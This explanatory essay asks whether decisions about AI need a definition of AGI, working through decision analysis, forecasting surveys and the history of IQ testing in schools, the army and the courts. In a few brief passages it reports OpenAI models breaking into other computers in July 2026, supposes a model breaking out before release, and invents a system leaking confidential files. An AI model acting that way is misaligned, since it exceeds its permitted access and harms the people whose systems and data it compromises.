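The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the lack of a definition is itself a reason not to build AGI. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles, but that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they want developers to build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead.

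Engineers can test a bridge by loading it with more than the heaviest traffic it is meant to carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such limit to test against. If testers tried a random sample of 1,000 of the things people will do with the system and found no failures, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of uses. But people keep finding new uses, and nobody can take a random sample of those in advance.

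Even if everyone accepted Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, testers would still have no list of the environments a system has to handle. Gebru and Torres say the missing piece is a statement of what the system is for, which developers could supply for a narrower product without any theory of intelligence.

Testers can still look for particular dangers without knowing everything a model might do. For example, they can check whether it helps people make a pathogen, and if it does, that is a good reason for a safeguard. Finding no danger is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The objection therefore undermines promises to prove a general system safe before release, and the case for adopting one quickly because of such a promise. It has little force against buying software for one specified task. It also doesn't count against Yudkowsky and Soares, who likewise want nobody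 to build superintelligence, but for different reasons.

According to a summary by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, she and Torres also argue that much of the drive to build AGI has roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the language of "safety" now provides cover for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. If they are right, that is a reason to ask who decides what counts as a benefit, but it has no bearing on whether a given system would pass a test.

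### Whether the warning makes a claim at all

Some critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* think it contains nothing to assess because, without a definition of intelligence, readers can't check whether machines will have it. They say a warning about wizards would read much the same. They also say Yudkowsky and Soares never show that success in chess or in predicting protein shapes, where the data and goals are clear, will carry over to scientific discovery, where they often aren't.

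The first complaint fails against the warning as Yudkowsky and Soares state it on their website. They ask what would happen if an AI could do world-class research thousands of times faster than the best human scientists. They allow that such a system might not be "truly intelligent" on some definitions, but say its impact would be enormous anyway. People can check whether a machine does research at that speed. The critics would have a stronger complaint about dates, since no year without superintelligence can refute a prediction that it will eventually arrive.

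The second complaint is that evidence is missing, and a definition would not supply it. Events have weakened this complaint since the book came out. If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, a machine has done high-level original mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof by exact rules, so mathematics is closer to chess than laboratory science is. The critics can still ask for evidence from fields where a result takes years to check, or where researchers disagree about which problem to work on.

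### Military plans that depend on future machines

The article in Military Strategy Magazine makes the best case that people must address the question of what intelligence is before acting. It points out that long-range military plans assume engineers can reproduce biological intelligence in machines, and that planners rarely state this assumption. If it is false, a force designed for 2035 may depend on machines that never become reliable enough.

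The reason for doubt is a 2021 argument by the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop that computation can never produce understanding. He expects AI to keep improving, but thinks it will always be prone to egregious mistakes and will never transfer knowledge smoothly between domains. In one of the article's examples of such mistakes, a vision system labelled an apple an iPod because somebody had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. In another, Marines evaded a person-detection system by doing somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. The author is agnostic about Bishop's argument but thinks strategists should stop ignoring it.

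Bishop's heavy reliance on Searle's Chinese room is a weak point. Searle supposes that a system can give the right answers without understanding. If so, a lack of understanding doesn't guarantee mistakes, and Bishop needs another reason to predict them. The failures in the article provide some reason, but they date from 2023 or earlier. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games count against the prediction that machines will always remain narrow, but a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to cause mistakes, is a much harder test than a game with fixed rules.

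A planner could reply that armed forces want useful engineering and don't care whether it amounts to intelligence. The article calls this an evasion. That criticism is fair when a plan counts on large future improvements, because the planner then needs some reason to expect them. It therefore weakens the case for restructuring a whole force because rivals will not wait, but not the case for buying equipment that already works, such as a naval drone that can find mines.

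Japan's ministry can make even its long-range plan without knowing whether machines can be intelligent. It does need to know how often uncrewed aircraft will fail at the jobs its helicopters do now, including when an enemy interferes. It can learn a good deal about that by flying both for a few years before it abolishes the helicopters. If it abolishes them first, it will be relying on a forecast about machines that nobody has built.

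## Working out whether a decision depends on the definition

Japan's defence ministry can plan its aircraft without a definition of intelligence, but some decisions may need one. The people involved can check by swapping one definition for another and seeing whether the best option changes. If the same option is best under every definition they might have in mind, they can leave the word undefined. If the best option changes, they should look for the property that changed it and ask about that property instead.

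### Swapping one definition for another

Suppose the director of a laboratory is deciding whether to test a new model on an isolated network, and her staff disagree about whether it is AGI. The model qualifies if AGI means a system that can take on tasks nobody trained it for, but nobody has shown that it qualifies if AGI means a system that learns any skill as efficiently as a person. She should isolate it under either definition, because it could break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. The definition of AGI is not decision-relevant here, since changing it would not change which option is best.

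An education ministry's decision to build a college for accountants can depend on the definition. The building would last forty years, and an adviser warns that AGI will arrive in the 2040s. If she means that machines will then do all of an accountant's work more cheaply, the ministry should probably not build. If she means that a model will match an educated adult on a set of cognitive tests, accountants may have work for decades afterwards and the college may be worth its cost.

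The ministry still doesn't have to settle what AGI is. The value of the college depends on how many accountants employers will hire in 2040 and 2050, so officials should ask the adviser to estimate that number. Her estimate will be the same whatever she means by "AGI". This approach fails when a statute or contract attaches a duty or payment to the term "AGI".

The sensible definitions to swap are those that the adviser, her sources or the people carrying out the decision may be using. If "AGI" could mean any program that can add, almost every decision would seem to depend on the definition. It also helps to look for options that nobody has proposed yet. Renting a building for ten years, for example, might be the ministry's best choice under either of the adviser's meanings.

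### Howard's clarity test

Replacing one vague word with another achieves little. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis in the 1960s, proposed a check for vagueness called the clarity test. One imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future but refuses to interpret anybody's words. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it means.

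"Will AGI arrive by 2035?" fails the clairvoyant test, because a clairvoyant who knew everything that every machine will do in 2035 still couldn't answer it. "Will AI be bad for accountants?" also fails. "Will the national labour survey for January 2040 count fewer than 50,000 accountants?" nearly passes, though it might need to specify whether trainees count and what happens if the government has abolished the survey.

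A question can pass the clarity test and still not help with the decision. The clairvoyant could say whether OpenAI will report $100 billion in profits, but the ministry couldn't use the answer to decide how many accountants to train. A decision-maker therefore needs the swap to find the property that matters, and the clarity test to check that it is described properly.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, advises governments to choose in advance some observable events that would make them revise their plans. Its examples include AI systems becoming able to complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research.

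Both are far clearer than "AGI", but the clairvoyant would have questions about each. A project might take a beginner several weeks and an expert three days, and a system might complete half of such projects or nearly all of them. Fifty per cent of AI research could mean half the hours, half the spending or half the published results. A company might automate 60 per cent of its researchers' hours but few of the decisions that determine whether the research succeeds. A government that adopted this trigger as it stands might end up arguing over its meaning just when it needed to act.

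Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that forecasters may mean when they predict AGI: a developer first has a system with the ability, then people use such systems widely, and then the effects on the economy or on security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, though software can spread much faster than electric motors did. The laboratory director has to worry about the first event, because a model can break out before anyone sells it, while the ministry should care mainly about the third.

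### What an answer is worth

A clear question may still not be worth answering. Howard's work also gave a way to calculate the most one should pay for an answer, called the *value of information*:

value of information = expected cost of the best option without the answer − expected cost of choosing after hearing it

This is zero if one would choose the same option whatever the answer turned out to be.

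In an invented example, a firm has bought an AI system that may send confidential files to outside addresses when it gets stuck. The probability that the system has this flaw is 0.2, and if it does, the firm will lose $100,000. Protection that prevents the whole loss costs $10,000. A test that shows for certain whether the system has the flaw costs $2,000.

| What the firm does | Calculation | Average cost |
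|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Protects now | 10 | 10 |
| Tests, then protects only if it finds the property | 2 + 0.2 × 10 | 4 |
| Waits for an agreed word, then protects | 0.3 × 20 + 10 | 16 |

Without a test, the firm's best option is to protect now, at a cost of 10. If it could learn the answer for free, it would buy protection only when needed, which is one case in five, at an average cost of 2. The answer is therefore worth up to 8, and a test that costs 2 would save the firm 6 on average.

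The firm can reach this conclusion without a precise probability, because testing first is the cheapest option whenever the probability is between about 2 and 80 per cent. Without a test, two managers who put it at 5 and 50 per cent would disagree about whether to protect the system, but they should agree to buy the test.

Now suppose a committee offers to settle whether the system is really intelligent. If the chance that the system leaks files is 0.2 whether or not it is intelligent, the firm will protect it whatever the committee decides, so the answer is worth nothing to the firm.

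The committee's answer would be worth something if systems that met its definition of intelligence were more likely to leak files. Suppose a third of such systems meet the definition, and half of those leak files, but only 5 per cent of the others do. The overall probability of a leak is still 0.2. The firm would now protect a system that met the definition, at a cost of 10, and leave one that didn't unprotected, at an average cost of 5. Its average cost would fall from 10 to about 6.7, so the committee's answer would be worth about 3.3. This is the best argument for caring about the word in such a case, because "intelligent" can be a rough guide to something harmful. But a perfect test for leaking would be worth 8, more than twice as much.

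Real tests make mistakes. If a test catches 90 per cent of the systems that leak and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of those that don't, the firm's average cost is 6.6, including the fee, which is still less than the cost of protecting every system. If it catches only 60 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms, a system that passes still has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. Leaving that system unprotected then has an expected loss of 10, the same as the price of protection, so the firm gains nothing from the test even if it is free. A test with poor construct validity for leaking, such as one that measures how well a system follows instructions in general, could easily be this bad.

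The size of the loss also matters. If a leak would cost 10,000 instead of 100, even the test that catches 90 per cent would be useless to the firm, because a system that passed would still have an expected loss of about 270, more than the 10 that protection costs. The firm should then buy the protection without testing.

### When it pays to wait

In the last row of the table, the firm puts off protecting the system until people agree on what to call it. If 30 per cent of the expected loss occurs during the wait, that costs 6 on average. The firm then pays 10 for the same protection it could have had at the start, for a total of 16, and gains nothing from the agreed word. Waiting of this kind could save money only if something else improved in the meantime, such as the price of protection falling below 4.

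It is different when defining the property is what makes a good test possible. Suppose nobody can test for leaks yet because the firm and its auditors haven't agreed on what counts as one. They may be unsure whether a summary of a confidential file counts, or only a copy. Until they agree, the firm can't have its answer for 2, and its best option is to protect now at 10. If it waits for the definition and then tests, its average cost is 4 plus whatever it loses in the meantime:

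- If 10 per cent of the expected loss falls during the wait, the total is 2 + 4 = 6, so waiting is better than protecting now.
- If 30 per cent does, the total is 6 + 4 = 10, the same as protecting now.
- If 50 per cent does, the total is 10 + 4 = 14, so the firm shouldn't wait.

These figures assume that the firm doesn't notice the early losses and that writing the definition costs nothing. In the first case, the firm could spend up to 4 on writing the definition and still do at least as well as if it protected now.

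The firm may also be able to act while it waits. If temporary protection costs 3, the firm can cover the system while the auditors work and then test it, for an average total cost of 7. That is cheaper than permanent protection, however much of the loss would have fallen during the wait.

In all of these cases, the auditors have to define a leak, which is much easier than defining intelligence. An agreed definition of intelligence would help in the same way only if somebody needed to test for intelligence itself.

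A government faces a problem like the firm's, but with several possible dangers to consider and no agreed probabilities. In September 2025 about eighty people from government, industry, universities and other organisations discussed AGI at a meeting in the US Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records that they defined it in very different ways. One speaker described AGI as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what was true, and a third described a system that could "automate the process of automation".

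A government would prepare differently under each of these definitions. It might plan for changes in employment under the first, protect its sources of information under the second, and track how far AI developers have automated their own research under the third. Participants therefore looked for "no-regrets" steps, which would help across a wide range of futures. One policy option that the Federation of American Scientists drew from the meeting is for the government to develop the ability to test advanced models independently. This would be useful under all three definitions, and it corresponds to buying the test in the firm's example.

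The name "no-regrets" slightly overstates the case for such steps, however, because four times in five the firm that tests first pays 2 to learn that its system was harmless. The test is still worth buying because it costs little compared with the mistakes it prevents, and a government would have to show that the same is true of its own tests.

### Advice to a president in RAND's exercise

There is some evidence that people's definitions affect the advice they give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants recommended what the US president should do. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because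 it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

Predd and colleagues report that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was available to respond, a judgement that "in turn relied on how that participant defined that technology".

Sarma and colleagues, describing the same exercises, write that recommendations "varied dramatically" with participants' definitions of AGI and with the lead time they believed they had. This claim is stronger because it adds the word "dramatically", and slightly different because it treats the definition and the lead time as separate influences. Sarma and colleagues also date the exercises to 2024, which RAND's summary of *Infinite Potential* does not.

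Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their text, and they list overstated confidence in a source's claims among the errors they had to correct. They checked their references and thank Predd, among others, for feedback, so the stronger wording may have some basis. But RAND's summary doesn't measure how far the recommendations differed, so the weaker wording is safer to rely on.

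Even the weaker wording doesn't show that the definitions influenced the advice. Participants used their own definitions, and someone who already wanted the government to move fast may have preferred one that implied AGI was close. The organisers could test for an influence by assigning definitions at random and comparing the advice.

Other disagreements in the exercise would probably have remained even if the participants had agreed on a definition, because they had different priorities. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

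Much of the advice also depended on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and participants wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. This suggests asking what the company's system could do that no rival system could, how many months a rival would need to catch up, and what the United States could do with the system in those months. With those answers, an official could advise the president without deciding whether the company was right to call its system AGI.

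### Which country leads in AI research

*AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (2020) concerns the meaning of "AI" rather than "AGI". In this study, Murdick, Dunham and Melot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a deliberately simple model of national competition. For each year from 2010 to 2019, they calculated what shares of the most cited one per cent of AI articles came from China, the United States and the European Union, then looked for the years in which China moved ahead.

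| Articles counted | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

An official who saw only the figures for AI as a whole would not have known that the United States still led in language processing. But computer vision and language processing are different parts of AI, so the different dates don't show that anyone disagreed about what AI is.

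The comparison of three methods for identifying AI articles is better evidence. The first searched for more than a hundred terms and patterns, the second combined keywords with machine learning, and the third, CSET's own, used a language model trained on the subject labels researchers put on their preprints. Only 18.8 per cent of all the articles they found appeared on all three lists. Agreement rose to 32 per cent among the most cited articles.

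Murdick and colleagues calculate that their method performed 68 per cent better on average than the other two. But they scored all three on articles from the repository whose labels their model had learned from, which gave it an advantage. A method can reproduce those labels very well and still miss work that a government would want to count as AI.

The Allen Institute for AI had projected that China would pass the United States in 2025, seven years later than CSET's date. The two definitions of an AI article overlapped by only 29 per cent, which may explain part of the difference. But the teams also used different rules to assign articles to countries, which changed the result for 10 per cent of them, and they handled ties in citation counts differently. Murdick and colleagues found that changing the database alone could move the crossing dates by one to three years. So nobody can attribute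 the full seven years to the definition.

CSET's study shows that a model's answer can change with the definition, but not that anyone made a different decision as a result. Suppose a science agency has money for twenty new posts in either computer vision or language processing. A better definition of AI would give it a more accurate national ranking, but it would learn more by finding out which field has good projects that lack staff. Murdick and colleagues recommend fitting the definition to the policy question and giving examples of what it includes and excludes.

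### Two definitions with dates decades apart

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive shift by much more than seven years depending on the definition. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers about two milestones. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked each participant about only one of the milestones.

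| When researchers answered | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The later date for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which the combined forecast of 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023.

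AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, almost two years after collecting them. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10 per cent of those invited responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at those venues. The answers also predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would predict today. They are still useful for comparing the two questions, because both groups answered at the same time.

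Even in the newest survey, researchers put the second milestone 56 years after the first. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so the second milestone, taken literally, can't come later than the first.

Perhaps they weren't taking the questions literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that some may have expected people to keep machines out of at least one job. That could explain a late date for when all human work disappears, but AI Impacts' definition only requires that people *could* build the machines. Researchers may also associate "occupation" with things they might not list as tasks, such as a nurse comforting a patient. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey still don't know why the difference is so large.

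The education ministry can see, without solving the puzzle, that the date it is given depends on which question its adviser has read about. If she had read only the forecast for tasks, she would have said 2042, and if she had read only the one for occupations, she would have said 2098. She is more likely to have read only the forecast for tasks because, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* points out, people have reported it far more widely. That analysis combined both sets of answers from the 2023 survey and, with some other changes of method, put the 50 per cent date at 2073. The combined date is a fairer summary of what researchers said, but it would fail Howard's clarity test because it doesn't correspond to either milestone.

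Even specialists can lose track of which definition goes with which date. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues correctly define high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task. But a later chapter on the same survey defines it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a much lower standard. Anyone who applied the 2047 date to this lower standard would probably expect machines to meet it later than they will.

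The forecasting site Metaculus has a stronger reason to define its terms exactly, because someone eventually has to decide whether each event has happened. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with roughly 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with roughly 1,900. Sarma and colleagues observe that a site like this has to choose a narrow, checkable target, which is easier to reach. They think this probably makes its dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A target chosen because it can be checked may therefore differ from what the reader wanted to know about.

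The four years between the Metaculus dates matter more for some decisions than for others. A team preparing security measures for 2029 would want to know which kind of system to expect by then. For a college meant to last until the 2060s, the difference between 2028 and 2032 hardly matters, but the difference between 2042 and 2098 could determine whether it is worth building.

Better definitions would not make all the forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people who share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Even if all the forecasters agreed on a date, college officials would still need to know how many accountants employers will want before and after it.

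## Lessons from intelligence tests that were used before their meaning was agreed

Schools, armies, employers and courts have relied on intelligence tests since 1905, though psychologists still disagree about what intelligence is. This is the longest record of people acting on the concept. Some decisions based on the tests helped the people who took them and others did them terrible harm, but an agreed definition would have changed few of those decisions.

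### Binet's classrooms and the US Army

In 1904 the French education ministry set up a commission on children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. Binet wanted to identify those who needed special teaching while relying less on the impressions of teachers and doctors. The scale he and Simon published the next year had thirty tasks in rough order of difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between two abstract words. Binet did not claim that it measured intelligence as a ruler measures length, and he objected to people who treated a low score as permanent. A school could find out within a year or two whether the special teaching helped.

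Hadow (1924), the report of a British official inquiry, considers what use state schools could make of tests of "educable capacity", a narrower idea than intelligence.

In 1917 and 1918, psychologists led by Robert Yerkes tested about 1.7 million men for the US Army. They gave a written test, Alpha, to men who could read English and a picture test, Beta, to men who couldn't, then graded everyone from A to E. The Army used the grades to help choose candidates for officer training and to spread able men among its units, and the psychologists recommended nearly 8,000 men for discharge. Many commanders distrusted the results, and the Army dropped the programme soon after the war. But nobody had used intelligence tests so widely before, and according to History Matters, a history website at George Mason University, the programme gave psychology new credibility.

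Boring, who had helped to run the Army's testing, said that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a limit on what anyone could conclude from a score. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he wishes psychologists had chosen a more technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. He mentions competent Army surgeons who scored low. Nobody doubted their value, and Boring saw no contradiction, since the tests covered only one of the many abilities a surgeon needs.

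When the testers reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, people exclaimed that the United States was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that what the tests measure stops growing at about that age. By the same reasoning, Americans are a nation of twenty-year-olds in height, which is not alarming because people normally stop growing taller by about twenty.

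The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in the *New Republic*. *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (Lippmann, 1922) made Binet's point that the tests do not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. In *The Abuse Of The Tests*, Lippmann accepted that they might be a considerable help in sorting children into school classes. In *The Future For The Tests*, he objected much more strongly to testers who claimed to measure heredity although their observations began at the age of four. Boring, himself a tester, also thought nobody yet had the data to settle whether intelligence was inherited. He and Lippmann disagreed less than their tone suggests, and neither needed a definition of intelligence to see which claims went beyond the evidence.

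### How well scores predict job performance

Employers wanted to know whether people with high scores would be better workers. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and overall job performance at 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. They found a correlation of 0.16, which they estimated at 0.22 after corrections.

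These numbers are easier to judge as bets. Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and bets that the one with the higher score will be the better worker. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the employer will win about this often:

| Estimate | Correlation | Bets won |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Sackett and colleagues, studies since 2000 | 0.22 | 57% |
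| Tossing a coin | 0 | 50% |

The first drop came mostly from a statistical mistake. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, studies before the 1970s typically found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.3, and corrections roughly doubled them. One correction allows for unreliable ratings of the workers. The other allows for *range restriction*, which happens when an employer hires only high scorers. The employer never sees how low scorers would have done, so the test looks less useful than it is.

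To correct for this, an analyst has to know how much narrower the spread of scores is among workers than among applicants. If a firm hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread among those hired is about 60 per cent of the applicants' spread, and the correction raises a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.32. But analysts could calculate the spread only from studies that had tested applicants. About 80 per cent of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom the firm had almost certainly hired in some other way, perhaps by interview. Sackett and colleagues showed that the spread among such workers is usually at least 90 per cent of the applicants' spread, which would raise 0.20 only to about 0.22. Earlier analysts had applied the large correction to both kinds of study, and one reviewer asked why nobody had published this finding forty years earlier.

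The second drop may reflect changes in work itself. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a hypothesis that manufacturing jobs dominated the older data and that employers now also judge people on teamwork, which depends less on the abilities the tests measure. They still think ability tests are the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, although nobody has yet rechecked the older figures for training in the same way.

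Some psychologists reject the lower figure. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that employers have long valued mental ability, so they may well have selected for it when hiring the workers who were later studied. It also objects that the average does not account for job complexity. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still argues for using the tests. The argument about range restriction depends on how firms chose their workers, so better hiring records could settle it without a definition of intelligence.

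The average correlation of 0.31 can also mislead a particular employer, because the true correlation varies a good deal between settings and would be below 0.13 in about one in ten. A firm that wants to know whether a test works for its own jobs therefore has to check.

### Immigration limits and forced sterilisation

A score can predict something useful without measuring what its name suggests. Recruits who did well on the Army's Alpha test may have made better clerks, but both the test and the job required reading English. For one question, recruits had to say whether Crisco, an American cooking fat, was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. If the test partly measured familiarity with the United States, it could help the Army choose clerks and still be a poor measure of inborn intelligence.

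In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the psychologist Carl Brigham used the Army's test scores to argue that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were naturally less intelligent than those from the north. In his data, immigrants who had lived in the United States for twenty years scored about as well as people born there, while recent arrivals did much worse. The obvious explanation is that the longer-settled immigrants had learned the language and the culture, but Brigham decided that the quality of immigrants had been falling. In 1930 he withdrew his conclusions and called his own study "without foundation".

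By then Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which limited each nationality to 2 per cent of the number living in the country in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Historians disagree about how much the tests contributed. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that the debates before the act continually invoked the Army data. Two years later, Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the record and found only one mention of the tests in more than 600 pages of floor debate, by a speaker who criticised them.

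That search is strong evidence that the tests did not cause the law, especially as Congress had already imposed national quotas in 1921, before Brigham's book. It is weaker evidence that the tests made no difference, because politicians may absorb an idea from newspapers without citing it. The scores most likely made an existing prejudice look scientific.

Intelligence tests played a more direct part in some sterilisation cases. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, the year before Binet's scale appeared in English, so the tests did not start the movement either, but they gave its supporters scores to cite. When Virginia wanted to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck, its witnesses gave her a mental age of nine and her mother one of just under eight, and described her baby as not quite normal. The Supreme Court approved the operation by eight votes to one in *Buck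 v. Bell* (1927). American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck's lawyer was an ally of the institution that held her, and that he called no witnesses. Buck's daughter, the baby in the case, made her school's honour roll.

An agreed definition of intelligence would not have saved Carrie Buck from sterilization. Even if every psychologist in the country had accepted one, and she had scored badly on a perfect test of it, her score would not have shown that her children would inherit low intelligence or given the state a right to operate on her.

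### Griggs and the link to the job

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long confined its black employees to its lowest-paid department. In July 1965, on the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it began requiring new employees to pass two tests to work in any other department. One was the Wonderlic, a short test of general intelligence, and the other tested mechanical understanding. The company had never checked whether either test predicted performance in its jobs, and white employees hired before the tests were introduced were doing the work satisfactorily.

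In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that when a test excludes black applicants at a much higher rate, the employer must show that the test is related to the job. The Court wrote that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

The justices did not need to decide whether the Wonderlic measured intelligence. Duke Power would have lost even if it did, because the company had no evidence that the jobs required a particular score. The ruling made the people who wanted to use the test responsible for providing that evidence, which they could gather.

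But the answer can change when the figures are revised. Sackett and colleagues calculate that removing the ability test from a set of six selection methods would reduce the set's correlation with job performance from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the revised ones. Ability tests also show the largest average gap between White and Black test-takers of any method in their comparison. An employer who could once defend such a test as indispensable may now have a fairer alternative that predicts performance almost as well.

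The rule also has gaps. It applies only where a test excludes one group more than another, so an employer can use a worthless test that excludes every group at the same rate. A 2025 executive order made cases under the rule a low priority for federal agencies, although employees can still sue.

### A score of 71

Courts could not avoid the concept of intelligence so easily in death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability, partly because it considered them less blameworthy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court left states to decide who qualifies, but referred to medical definitions. These require significantly below-average intellectual functioning and significant difficulty with everyday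 skills such as communication and self-care, both beginning before the age of eighteen.

Many states tested the first part with an IQ of 70 or below. Florida treated 70 as an absolute limit, so a prisoner who scored 71 could not present any other evidence. But a person who takes several IQ tests will get somewhat different scores, and psychologists describe the usual size of that variation with a *standard error*. For a score of 71 and a standard error of 2.5:

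- One standard error either way gives a range of 68.5 to 73.5, which should contain the person's true score about 68 per cent of the time.
- Two standard errors either way give a range of 66 to 76, which should contain it about 95 per cent of the time.

Both ranges include 70, so a score of 71 can't show that someone is above the limit. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court ruled that states must take this error into account and let such a prisoner present other evidence. The Court wrote that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", but courts still needed a cutoff for refusing to hear more evidence. With a standard error of 2.5, a range of two standard errors either side of 75 just reaches 70, while the same range around 76 does not. In practice the ruling moved that cutoff from 70 to about 75.

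The safeguard worked because the standard error describes how scores vary when a person repeats a test, and psychologists can measure that without agreeing on what intelligence is. It works less well when a prisoner has taken many tests.

#### Five scores for one man

Joseph Smith, convicted of a 1997 murder in Alabama, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, all above 70. Alabama wanted to execute him, but lower federal courts found that he was intellectually disabled, relying on the scores' margins of error, his school records and psychologists' evidence. The other evidence was mixed too. He read at a fourth-grade level at the time of the crime but scored at an eleventh-grade level on a later reading test.

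The Supreme Court took the case to decide how judges should treat several scores, and the lawyers suggested a number of methods.

| How one reads the five scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5, with a range of 70.7 to 76.3 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3, with a range of 69.4 to 75.2 |
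| Lowest score minus one standard error | 69 |

A composite is a single score for all the tests together. It is lower than the average because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. The two composites here are illustrative, assuming a standard error of 3 on each test and using two standard errors for the range. They show that even the most rigorous method can put Smith on either side of the line, depending on how closely the tests correlate.

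The Supreme Court chose none of these methods. On 21 May it dismissed the appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without deciding the question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026).

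Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, pointed out that none of the expert witnesses had combined the scores by any of the proposed methods. They had used clinical judgement and considered both Smith's scores and how he functioned. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that a court estimating someone's IQ should consider only test scores and sound statistics. He conceded that there is no such thing as a "real" IQ. He used "true" IQ to mean the average score a person would get over many repeated tests, which is close to Boring's definition.

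This disagreement is partly about what "intellectual functioning" means, and Smith's life depended on it. If it means his average score over many tests, he would have struggled to prove that his was 70 or below. If it means a condition that doctors diagnose from scores and behaviour together, he had a good case. Hall's margin of error could keep the question open for him, but a judge could not use it to choose between these meanings.

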